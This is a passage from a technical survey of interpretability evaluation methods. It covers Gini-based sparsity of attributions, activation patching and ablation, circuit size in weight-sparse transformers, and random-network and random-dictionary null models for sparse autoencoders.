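Myana and colleagues tried one measure that does depend on position, the size of the map after JPEG compression. A smooth region usually compresses better than scattered dots. But a sharp, accurate outline can also compress badly, so file size doesn't separate noise from useful detail.

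### Where conciseness is useful

Conciseness is better evidence of a good map when researchers already know that the right explanation is sparse. In the house-number photographs, the digit to be classified rarely reaches the left and right edges, so a good map should have little attribution there. Shih and colleagues divided the average attribution at the edges by the average in the centre.

| Version of integrated gradients | Gini | Edge attribution relative to centre |
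|---|---|---|
| Black baseline | 0.606 | 0.268 |
| Expected gradients | 0.615 | 0.217 |
| Nearest training image of the other class | 0.713 | 0.128 |
| GANMEX baseline | 0.783 | 0.113 |

The more concise versions also had less attribution in the wrong place. The comparison covers only one dataset and four versions of a method, but the second column is an independent check.

Conciseness is also a reasonable basis for choosing between equally faithful maps. If two explanations of a loan decision predict the effect of changing the applicant's details equally well, the one that mentions three details is easier to use than the one that mentions thirty. The maps need to divide the input into the same parts and treat negative scores in the same way. The faithfulness test should depend on the size of the attributions as well as their order. Otherwise, squaring the attributions would make a map more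 concentrated without changing its faithfulness score.

### Training with a Gini penalty

Erion and colleagues went further and made conciseness part of training. They took the average absolute attribution of each feature over all the training examples, $\bar\phi_i$, and added this term to the loss:

$$-2\lambda\, G(\bar\phi)$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. They preferred this penalty to an L1 penalty on the weights because L1 can favour a less sparse model. For example, a weight of 1 on one feature has an L1 norm of 1, while a weight of 1/(2*p*) on each of *p* features gives a norm of ½.

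Because the penalty averages attributions across patients before computing the Gini, it encourages the network to use the same few features for every patient. If there are three features and three patients' predictions each depend on a different one, each patient's map has a Gini of 0.67, but the average attributions are equal and have a Gini of 0.

Erion and colleagues trained networks to predict whether patients would survive for ten years from 35 kinds of medical information. They trained each network on only 100 of about 13,000 patients and repeated the experiment 200 times with different samples. Networks trained with the Gini penalty were sparser and more accurate on new patients than those trained with several alternatives, including L1 penalties on the weights. The accuracy on new patients is an independent sign that the sparsity was useful. The benefit depended on which attributions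 they made sparse, since applying the Gini penalty to plain gradients instead of expected gradients made the models sparser but no more accurate than those trained with other standard penalties.

Another experiment in the same paper used a penalty that spread attribution out by encouraging related genes to have similar attributions. The task was to predict how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs from the activity of their genes. The penalty improved the predictions, but had no benefit when the researchers replaced the known relationships between genes with random ones. Sparsity had helped with the medical records, so the right penalty depends on what researchers know about the problem.

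Later comparisons have supported expected gradients as an attribution method. Klein and colleagues found that it was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and stability, but on images it ranked last of the 17 methods on all three conciseness scores.

### Sparse attention as an explanation

Attention weights look like a ready-made attribution map because they show how strongly a network draws on each position in a text. They are never negative and add up to 1, so researchers can compute their entropy directly. The usual softmax gives every position some weight. Alternatives such as sparsemax can give most positions a weight of exactly zero, and some researchers argued that this made attention easier to interpret by leaving only a few words to consider.

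Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested this argument on three text classification tasks in *Is Sparse Attention More Interpretable?* (2021). Attention usually applies to vectors inside the network rather than to the words themselves, and the vector at the position of "not" may also contain information about the words around it. The researchers found only a weak relationship between each word and the vector at the same position, whether or not the attention was sparse. A network could therefore attend to a single position and still depend on many words. They found no other way to get from sparse attention to a small set of influential words, and concluded that sparsity might even make attention less plausible as an explanation.

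Low entropy can also have a cause unrelated to the text. When an attention head defaults to the first token, its attention is very concentrated but explains almost nothing.

The later benchmark by Klein and colleagues gives another reason for caution about attention maps, though it didn't test sparse attention. On images, the rankings of the three attention-based methods varied especially widely between faithfulness tests, from near the top on some to near the bottom on others. The method that combined attention with a measure of each part's relevance to the predicted class mostly did better than raw attention weights.

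## Judging whether an effect is localised

Researchers can change part of a network and measure how the output changes, instead of estimating importance from gradients or attention weights. In activation patching, they run the network on one input but replace one component's activation with the value it had on another input. The resulting change in the output is that component's effect. Ablation, which Avrahamy and colleagues used to test ROTATE's channels, measures effects similarly but needs no second input. If a few components have nearly all of the effect, researchers call the behaviour localised.

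Concentrated effects are more direct evidence about a mechanism than concentrated activations, because a component can be very active without influencing the output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) gives an example from a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Two attention heads in its first layer had equally concentrated attention, each with an entropy of 0.22, but ablating one had a large effect on the output, while ablating the other had almost none.

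### Scoring a split of activation space

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, use the Gini coefficient of patching effects to judge whether they have divided a layer's representation space correctly. They want each subspace (a group of directions at right angles to the other groups) to hold one variable, such as the previous token or the current position.

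Their method needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a variable takes only one value at a time, since the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". If a subspace holds a single variable, the activations inside it lie along a limited set of directions, so each has a close neighbour. A subspace that mixes two variables has to hold every combination of their values, which are further apart. The method therefore looks for a rotation *R* that minimises

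$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{s}\sum_{n=1}^{M} \bigl\lVert \hat h_n^{(s)} - \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)} \bigr\rVert$$

where $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the *n*th rotated activation in subspace *s*, and *n*\* is its nearest neighbour there. Training starts with subspaces of 32 dimensions and merges pairs that share too much information.

To test the result, Huang and Hahn used two tasks that researchers already understand how GPT-2 small performs. In one, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They patched one subspace at a time with its value from a sentence in which the names were swapped, and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell. If the subspaces match the model's variables, patching a single subspace should produce nearly all of the effect.

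After looking at a few examples, they concluded that a Gini above 0.6 is good, about 0.5 means partial concentration, and below 0.3 means no significant concentration. In the other task, the model has to choose an end year later than the start year. Patching one of the 13 subspaces lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, the next largest effect was 5.4 points, and the Gini was 0.72.

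A split can score well just because one very large subspace contains almost everything, and therefore has almost all of the effect, so Huang and Hahn also compute the Gini after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions. A split could still score well if a few small subspaces hold most of the variance, so they compute a third version after dividing by variance. The three versions can disagree. This table shows three of the 11 subspaces from a baseline that splits the layer by principal components.

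| Subspace | Variance | Effect | Effect per 100 dimensions | Effect per 1,000 units of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 dimensions | 300 | 1.48 | 0.77 | 4.95 |
| 64 dimensions | 200 | 0.76 | 1.19 | 3.85 |
| 32 dimensions | 10,700 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| **Gini over all 11** | | **0.46** | **0.22** | **0.52** |

The effect appears partly concentrated on the raw score, but much of that score comes from differences in subspace size. If every dimension had the same effect, the raw Gini would still be 0.32. Dividing each subspace's effect by its number of dimensions removes the influence of size, and the score falls to 0.22. Dividing by variance doesn't remove it, because ten of the subspaces have similar variances despite their different sizes. A good split should therefore score well on all three versions.

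The new method scored 0.71 on average across five tests and all three versions. Subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents scored 0.56, the two principal-component baselines 0.38 and 0.32, and a random rotation 0.21. The training objective doesn't include patching effects, so the result is good evidence that the method finds real structure. The 0.71 is somewhat inflated because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using the same tests, but even the worst setting scored 0.52.

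Patching a subspace can also produce an effect that never occurs in the network's normal use. Suppose one direction varies with the input but influences nothing, while another never varies but would influence the output if it did. Patching along the diagonal between them changes the value along the second direction, so the diagonal appears to influence the output. Huang and Hahn argue that their method is unlikely to choose such a diagonal, because the two resulting subspaces would share a lot of information.

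### Why 0.6 is not a general threshold

The limit of 1 − 1/*N* applies to effects as it does to active latents, so the Gini can't reach 0.6 with two components, however localised the effect is. With many components, 0.6 is easy to reach. If 400 neurons in a layer of 1,000 were equally important and the rest had no effect, the Gini would be 0.6. Even with 11 subspaces, an effect spread equally over four of them scores 0.64. Dividing by the maximum raises that score to 0.70, so it doesn't solve this problem.

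The largest component's share and the participation ratio are easier to interpret. In the task with years, one subspace has 66 per cent of the total effect and the participation ratio is 2.2. For the raw effects of the principal-component baseline, the figures are 28 per cent and 6.0. Adding components with no effect would change neither statistic. As with attributions, researchers have to treat negative effects separately, because a component can work against the answer.

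### Counting the parts of a circuit

Another way to measure localisation is to count the parts of the smallest circuit, or set of components, that can still perform a task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

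They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They found a circuit for each task as follows:

1. Give every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream.
2. Train the switches to keep the error on the task low with as few nodes as possible. A node that is off always outputs its average over the training data.
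3. Adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss.
4. Count the edges, which are the non-zero weights between the remaining nodes.

On average, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with comparable loss on the training data. The circuit for closing strings had only 12 nodes and nine edges. The procedure tests sufficiency, because the circuit has to perform the task with every other node fixed at its average activation. Gao and colleagues also tested necessity by ablating only the circuit, which severely damaged performance.

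One circuit also allowed researchers to predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets should close a list, a model averaged a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should dilute this average, and the full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The correct prediction is stronger evidence than a small edge count because it was tested on inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

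Sparser weights gave sparser activations, as measured by the kurtosis of the residual stream. But Gao and colleagues also limited activations directly, allowing only a quarter of those at each node location to be non-zero. Tightening this limit eventually worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size.

The main drawback of the sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. The researchers also had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable.

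### Edges, nodes and faithfulness

The 16-fold difference depends partly on counting edges. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model might have ten. Many of the dense model's edges may do almost nothing. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that removing the least effective 70 per cent of a trained transformer's "virtual weights" worsened its loss by only 0.01. The switches that Gao and colleagues trained remove nodes but not individual edges, so the circuits in their dense models probably include many edges that the task doesn't need. Dense models can also have fairly small circuits when measured in nodes, such as the roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement.

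*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much a circuit's apparent size can depend on whether we count weights or nodes. Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a trained image classifier, retrained it to recover accuracy, and found a circuit for each of 100 image classes. The circuits contained about three times fewer weights than the original model's circuits after 70 per cent pruning, and about nine times fewer after 90 per cent. But they used 15.6 to 15.9 per cent of the nodes, compared with 15.0 per cent originally. Zhang suggests that a network trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, while later pruning only removes weights from a computation that is already organised. The smaller circuits that Gao and colleagues found may therefore be a real benefit of sparse training, but we can't establish this from edge counts alone.

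A small circuit may also perform the task differently from the full model. Drori (2026) replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, but found evidence that the circuits don't reflect the models' true computations. One problem, Zhang explains, is that switching off nodes shrinks the activations, so the next normalisation step amplifies those that remain. A few nodes can then make up for the missing ones in a way that never happens in the full model. Circuits trained on correct answers can also learn to fix the model's mistakes. Zhang therefore limited the amplification and trained the circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions, including wrong ones.

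A separate experiment provides evidence for Zhang's circuits. Zhang removed 70 per cent of the original model's weights without retraining, then restored some of them. Restoring weights in a class's own circuit recovered 93 per cent of the lost confidence in the correct class with one pruning method and 81 per cent with another. Restoring the same number in other classes' circuits or among random nodes recovered at most 42 per cent.

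### When ablations mislead

Ablating an important component may have little effect if other components compensate. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) studied this self-repair in the GPT-2 small attention heads that copy the right name in a task about Mary and John. When these heads were ablated, some later heads copied the name instead, and others that normally suppress the name suppressed it less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found partial compensation for many later heads in Pythia-1B.

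Self-repair can make an effect look less localised than it is. Suppose one head contributes 10 units to an answer and nine others contribute 1 unit each, which gives a Gini of 0.43. If other parts of the network compensate for 8 of the 10 units when the main head is removed, its measured effect is only 2, and the Gini falls to 0.08.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is already present before the ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the strength of the signal in these core neurons, λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement). They then measured the contribution *E* of other neurons and directions further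 on:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 such neurons and directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the core's signal in the normal model. Weakening the core also weakens this opposition, which looks like a repair even though nothing new has become active.

The measured effect depends on the intervention. Replacing a core neuron's activation with zero, with an average or with its value on another input (patching) changes λ by different amounts, so two studies can get different Gini coefficients for the same network. Patching also misses components that have the same value on both inputs. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that copies a variable's name. If the name is the same in both versions of a prompt, patching has no effect on the part that copies it, even though the task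 depends on that part.

Some effects appear only when researchers change several components together. If either of two heads can supply an answer, ablating one does nothing, but ablating both removes the answer. A Gini coefficient computed from separate ablations would miss both heads. Ahmad and colleagues observed a related pattern in models with two core neurons, where small disturbances to both neurons at once changed later components' contributions by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each alone. Methods that search for whole circuits can detect such combinations because they switch off many nodes at once.

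A component that matters for every task causes the opposite problem, because it can make each task look localised without explaining what is specific to that task. If four components have effects of (10, 1, 0, 0) on one task and (10, 0, 1, 0) on another, both tasks have a Gini of 0.70, almost entirely because of the first component. The outlier coordinate that Nazari and colleagues set to zero would probably dominate many tasks like this. In Zhang's original model, 2.66 per cent of the nodes appeared in at least 90 per cent of the class circuits, about 14 times as many as in random circuits of the same sizes. Researchers can identify these shared components by also measuring effects on unrelated tasks.

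Even a component that isn't shared so widely may do other jobs elsewhere. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* points out that components can have different functions on different inputs, and Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes in their circuits kept a single meaning across all the training data. A circuit for one task therefore doesn't fully describe what its components do.

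### Finding changes that an SAE barely registers

In some cases, researchers want effects to be spread evenly. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, measures how far an SAE's latents move when a sentence changes in an important way, such as from "3 doses" to "8 doses". For latent vectors *z* before the change and *z′* after it, the response is

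$$D = \frac{\lVert z' - z \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Balogh computes the Gini of these responses over a family of similar changes, such as number swaps or negations. A high Gini means that the SAE responds much more strongly to some changes than to others, and the lowest values of *D* identify the ones it barely registers.

Adding this Gini to the training loss lowered the Gini by 0.23 to 0.29 in SAEs for three language models, with almost no change in reconstruction error. An SAE that responded equally weakly to every change would have a Gini of 0, so a lower Gini alone would not show an improvement. Balogh therefore also reports the average of the weakest fifth of the responses, which rose by 0.06 for GPT-2 and 0.13 for the other two models. The weakest responses also rose for kinds of change that Balogh had not used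 in training.

Stronger responses are not always better. The training families included typing errors and synonyms, and many applications would need an SAE to respond less to those than to a changed dose. The method also measures only the latents' response, so a larger response doesn't guarantee that a system using them will detect the change.

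## Checking a statistic against random networks and random dictionaries

A trained network can score well on a sparsity statistic for reasons unrelated to its training. To check for this, researchers compute the same statistic on an untrained null model.

### The procedure

1. Compute the statistic on the trained network or SAE.
2. Replace the learned part with random values, but keep anything else that could produce the same number by itself, such as the size of the weights, the token frequencies in the text and any L0 that the researcher sets. Compute the statistic again.
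3. Compute it on a noise control, which has no structure to find. This gives the floor.
4. Report the difference between the first two results, over several random seeds, with the floor beside it.

Suppose a layer of ReLU neurons has a Gini coefficient of 0.9. If its weights were random and it had no biases, the inputs to the neurons would be roughly Gaussian with a mean of zero, so ReLU would set half of the outputs to zero. The nonzero outputs alone would have a Gini of √2 − 1, and the formula for lists with zeros gives 0.71 for the whole layer. Training therefore accounts for only 0.19 of the 0.9. In a TopK SAE, the difference between the trained and random versions would be close to zero, because *k* and the number of latents nearly fix the Gini in both.

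The choice of null model determines what the difference means.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights of the same mean and variance | architecture, weight sizes, text | training produced the result |
| The same, with the trained token embeddings | also the vectors for single tokens | the later layers learned something |
| Random rotation of the activations | lengths and angles | the axes are special |
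| SAE with random directions | the trained network, L0, dictionary size | learning the dictionary mattered |
| Shuffled labels | the activations | the activations are related to the labels |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also suggests resetting one block of the network at a time and using partly trained checkpoints. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of places they tested. The paper produces a similar result with BERT, a language model, after randomizing all its weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove those correlations. Effects that are large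 compared with chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to catch, because no such correction will identify them.

Matching the sparsity is easy to get wrong. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which studies a transformer that models patients' disease histories, compares its SAE with four sparse alternatives, including random directions. The comparison is good practice, but the SAE had 18.3 active latents on average and the alternatives had about 14, so any advantage for the SAE could come partly from having more active latents.

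### SAEs on random transformers

The best-known test of this kind is by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
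- the model as it was before training began
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never has the same vector twice.

The SAEs were mostly TopK, with a *k* of 32. For each one, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents. In the main test, a judge saw passages with some tokens marked and decided from the description whether the marks were in the right places.

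In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Explained variance and the similarity between activations and reconstructions also separated the noise control from the rest more clearly than they separated trained versions from random ones. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

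AutoInterp scores did not distinguish bad SAEs from good ones either. An SAE for the one-billion-parameter Pythia with a *k* of only 4 and a very small dictionary reconstructed activations much worse than usual, but its AutoInterp scores were about the same as usual.

The versions with matched noise resembled the trained model more than the untrained model did, especially in L1 for larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. If so, a researcher who used only the untrained model as a null could mistake a change in weight size for a change in structure.

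### Why random networks look sparse

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that the text is already sparse and random layers preserve this. Suppose that an input is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where *z* is mostly zeros. Multiplying by any matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The feature directions are now the columns of *WD*, but *z* is as sparse as before, so we can still train an SAE to recover it. This argument covers only linear steps, but in a small example with three sparse features in two dimensions, the structure also survived a random network with a ReLU.

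The second explanation is that random layers add sparsity. The researchers tested this by comparing artificial data, made from 512 features in 256 dimensions with about five active at once, with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. SAEs could describe the artificial data much more sparsely than the noise at the same explained variance. After both had passed through a random two-layer network, the difference was small, which suggests that the network's output is fairly sparse regardless of its input. Passing word embeddings through a random network also made them easier to describe sparsely.

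The researchers measured sparsity in these plots as L1 divided by the *square root* of L2. Unlike L1/L2, this measure depends on scale, so doubling every entry raises it by 41 per cent. A random network could therefore seem to make its input sparser just by shrinking it. The researchers also plotted L0 and the Hoyer measure, which are safer for this comparison. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

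### Token entropy

One statistic did differ between trained and random models. For each latent, Heap and colleagues added up its activation on each distinct token in its strongest examples, then computed the entropy of the tokens' shares of the total. This entropy is 0 for a latent that fires only on "small" and log 8, or 2.08, for one that fires equally on eight different tokens.

In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. One latent from the middle of an untrained model responded to the token "trainers" regardless of its meaning. Its top three examples all contained the word, but they were about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes.

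High entropy combined with a high AutoInterp score is more convincing evidence of learning than high entropy alone. The noise control also had consistently high entropy, but its latents fired on many unrelated tokens, and their descriptions failed to predict when they fired. In random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower AutoInterp scores. Only the trained model had a group of latents that scored highly on both, firing on many different tokens that still fitted one description. Papers could report the share of latents that score highly on both.

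The measure can miss a latent's use of context. For example, a latent that fires on "bank" only when the text is about rivers has an entropy of 0. Like other statistics based on the strongest examples, the measure also excludes weak activations.

### Where trained and random models do differ

Some studies have been able to tell trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found that AutoInterp scores distinguished the two well in one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia models, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

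Dictionary size may explain part of the trend in Pythia. With 64 latents per dimension, the SAEs had about 33,000 latents for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest, while Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Only the larger dictionaries could have a separate latent for every token, and single-token latents are easy to describe. But dictionary size can't fully explain the trend, because the very small dictionary on the one-billion-parameter model also had high scores.

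The chess result fits the first explanation for sparsity in random networks. Useful chess concepts depend on how the pieces are arranged, which single tokens don't reveal. A random network that only preserves its input therefore won't yield latents for these concepts. This suggests that a null test is most informative when single tokens don't reveal the concepts of interest.

Even among trained models, a high AutoInterp score is a poor guide to whether an SAE is useful for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared 90 SAEs across three language models and found a rank correlation of 0.30 between AutoInterp score and usefulness for steering. In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with the higher AutoInterp score is better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50,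 but slightly negative at L0s of 520 and 820.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A second kind of null model keeps the trained network and randomises the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) begins with experiments on artificial data, including the one described earlier, in which only TopK SAEs recovered the 3,200 known features. The data had 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active features, and the SAEs had an L0 of 20.

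Every feature was equally common in that experiment. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs then explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and TopK SAEs recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. The L0 was correct on average, so the mixing caused by too low an L0 does not fully explain these failures.

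The results may not carry over to language models in detail. Random directions in 100 dimensions overlap about five times as much as in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. The ranking of designs is also unsettled. On SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features worst of the four designs, whereas the paper that introduced the benchmark found they had the best latents.

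For real activations, the researchers trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions:

- *Frozen decoder.* The directions in the dictionary are random and never change. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder's directions are random. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with where they started.

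The paper's headline is that these baselines match ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on AutoInterp, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the best baseline is not the same one each time. These are the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
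| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the ordinary SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but was further behind on probing.

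The ordinary SAEs also beat the baselines more often than the headline result suggests. Across two designs, three layers and five baselines, the difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing with one latent, and 20 for causal editing. With only three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

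### How random are the baselines?

The probing result for the frozen decoder is less surprising than it looks, because probing uses only the latents' activations, which come from the trained encoder. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test, and probing still scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will be related to almost any concept by chance. A probing score therefore needs a baseline that selects from the same number of latents.

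The causal editing test swaps some of a token's latents with those of another token, so that the model might place Paris in Japan, for example, while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE. At that layer, and at layer 19 of Gemma, the close scores mainly show that none of the SAEs worked well. The informative comparison is at layer 12 of Gemma, where the ordinary SAE scored well above 0.5 and the soft-frozen SAE matched the ordinary one.

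A soft-frozen dictionary can be less than fully random, because a cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees from its start. At that limit, the direction is 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction that can be learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with a learned feature can therefore reach about 0.6, while a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature.

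Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature, but a latent can still learn a great deal about a feature without matching it that closely.

Their own results suggest that the permitted movement matters. These figures are again for BatchTopK in layer 12:

| Minimum cosine with the starting direction | Explained variance | Causal editing |
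|---|---|---|
| 1 (completely frozen) | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Allowing each direction to turn by just 18 degrees recovered most of the loss. The soft-frozen decoder therefore tests whether a score requires latents to match features closely, and the causal editing score does not. It doesn't test whether the score requires learning. The completely frozen decoder is the better null model for that, and ordinary SAEs clearly beat it on editing.

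The editing test also trains a mask to choose which latents to swap. With 73,728 latents available, training may find a useful combination even if no latent means anything on its own. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves, which seems right.

### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE's directions reflect the network and not its random starting point, a second SAE with a different seed should find them too. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measure this with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. It pairs each of the *D* directions in one dictionary with a different direction in the other, choosing the pairing σ with the highest total similarity:

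$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{D}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \bigl|\cos(d_i, d'_{\sigma(i)})\bigr|$$

Identical dictionaries score 1. The score for unrelated dictionaries depends on their size. It is about 0.15 for 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of an SAE for Pythia-160M. For 16 random directions in eight dimensions, a rough calculation gives 0.6.

The second figure matters for one of the paper's experiments, which used 16 known features in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs matched the true features with a score of 0.97, while SAEs with an L1 penalty scored 0.63. Random directions would score about as well as the L1 SAEs, so 0.63 is not evidence of partial success.

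On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs from different seeds reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. The researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so ordinary settings may give lower agreement. Agreement rose with firing frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. Latents with similar directions also had similar descriptions. A language model rated the descriptions' similarity on a scale of 1 to 10, giving 8.3 for the best-matched pairs and 1.7 for the worst.

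The average cosine of 0.80 also implies that ordinary training moves most directions much further than the soft-frozen baseline allows, at least in this model. If two soft-frozen latents with different starting directions both turned as far as they could towards the same feature, only their learned parts would overlap, so their cosine would be about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

Researchers can also measure agreement for individual latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 and counted two latents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The average latent had a match in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. Stable latents were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect AutoInterp score.

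SAEs can have low agreement with each other even when their latents are right. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, it matched the features with a score of 0.95, but two such SAEs agreed with each other at only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, each run had several good ways to represent the same feature. High agreement doesn't prove that the latents are right, since two SAEs could learn the same absorbed or mixed latents.

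Agreement between SAEs can keep improving after other scores have levelled off. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million (the full SAE). By 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction and several other benchmark scores were often close to those of the full SAE, and AutoInterp scores were sometimes higher with less data. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a close match in the full SAE rose from 2.2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 16.9 per cent at 25 million and 28.9 per cent at 50 million.

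This experiment varied the amount of data, so it does not directly test agreement between seeds. The SAEs may also have shared a starting point. In two of the three matched pairs the paper gives as examples, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting directions were unrelated. A shared start would tend to raise agreement, so independent runs might match even less well.

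### Knockoffs and false discoveries

Researchers often search a dictionary for latents related to a concept, such as positive sentiment. If none of 32,768 latents had any connection with sentiment, about 1,600 would still pass a test at the 5 per cent level. Knockoffs, a method from statistics, estimate how many discoveries are false by giving each latent a fake competitor. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to an SAE for Pythia-70M:

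1. Take the 512 latents with the highest average activation on 4,096 film-review sentences.
2. Create a knockoff of each one. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the real latents do, but are generated without looking at the sentiment labels.
3. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with an L1 penalty on its weights.
4. For each latent *j*, subtract the size of its knockoff's weight from the size of its own. Call the result $W_j$.

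If a latent tells the classifier nothing that the others don't, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by at least *t* is therefore an estimate of how many win by at least *t* through luck. The method selects latents above the smallest *t* for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

Here 0.1 is the target false discovery rate, the average share of selected latents that are false. The method selected 129 of the 512, so at most 11 can have lost by the same margin. About 13 of the 129 could be false, though the guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions, not this particular set.

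The guarantee also depends on the knockoffs being realistic. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. A classifier might treat a real latent differently from its knockoff for that reason alone.

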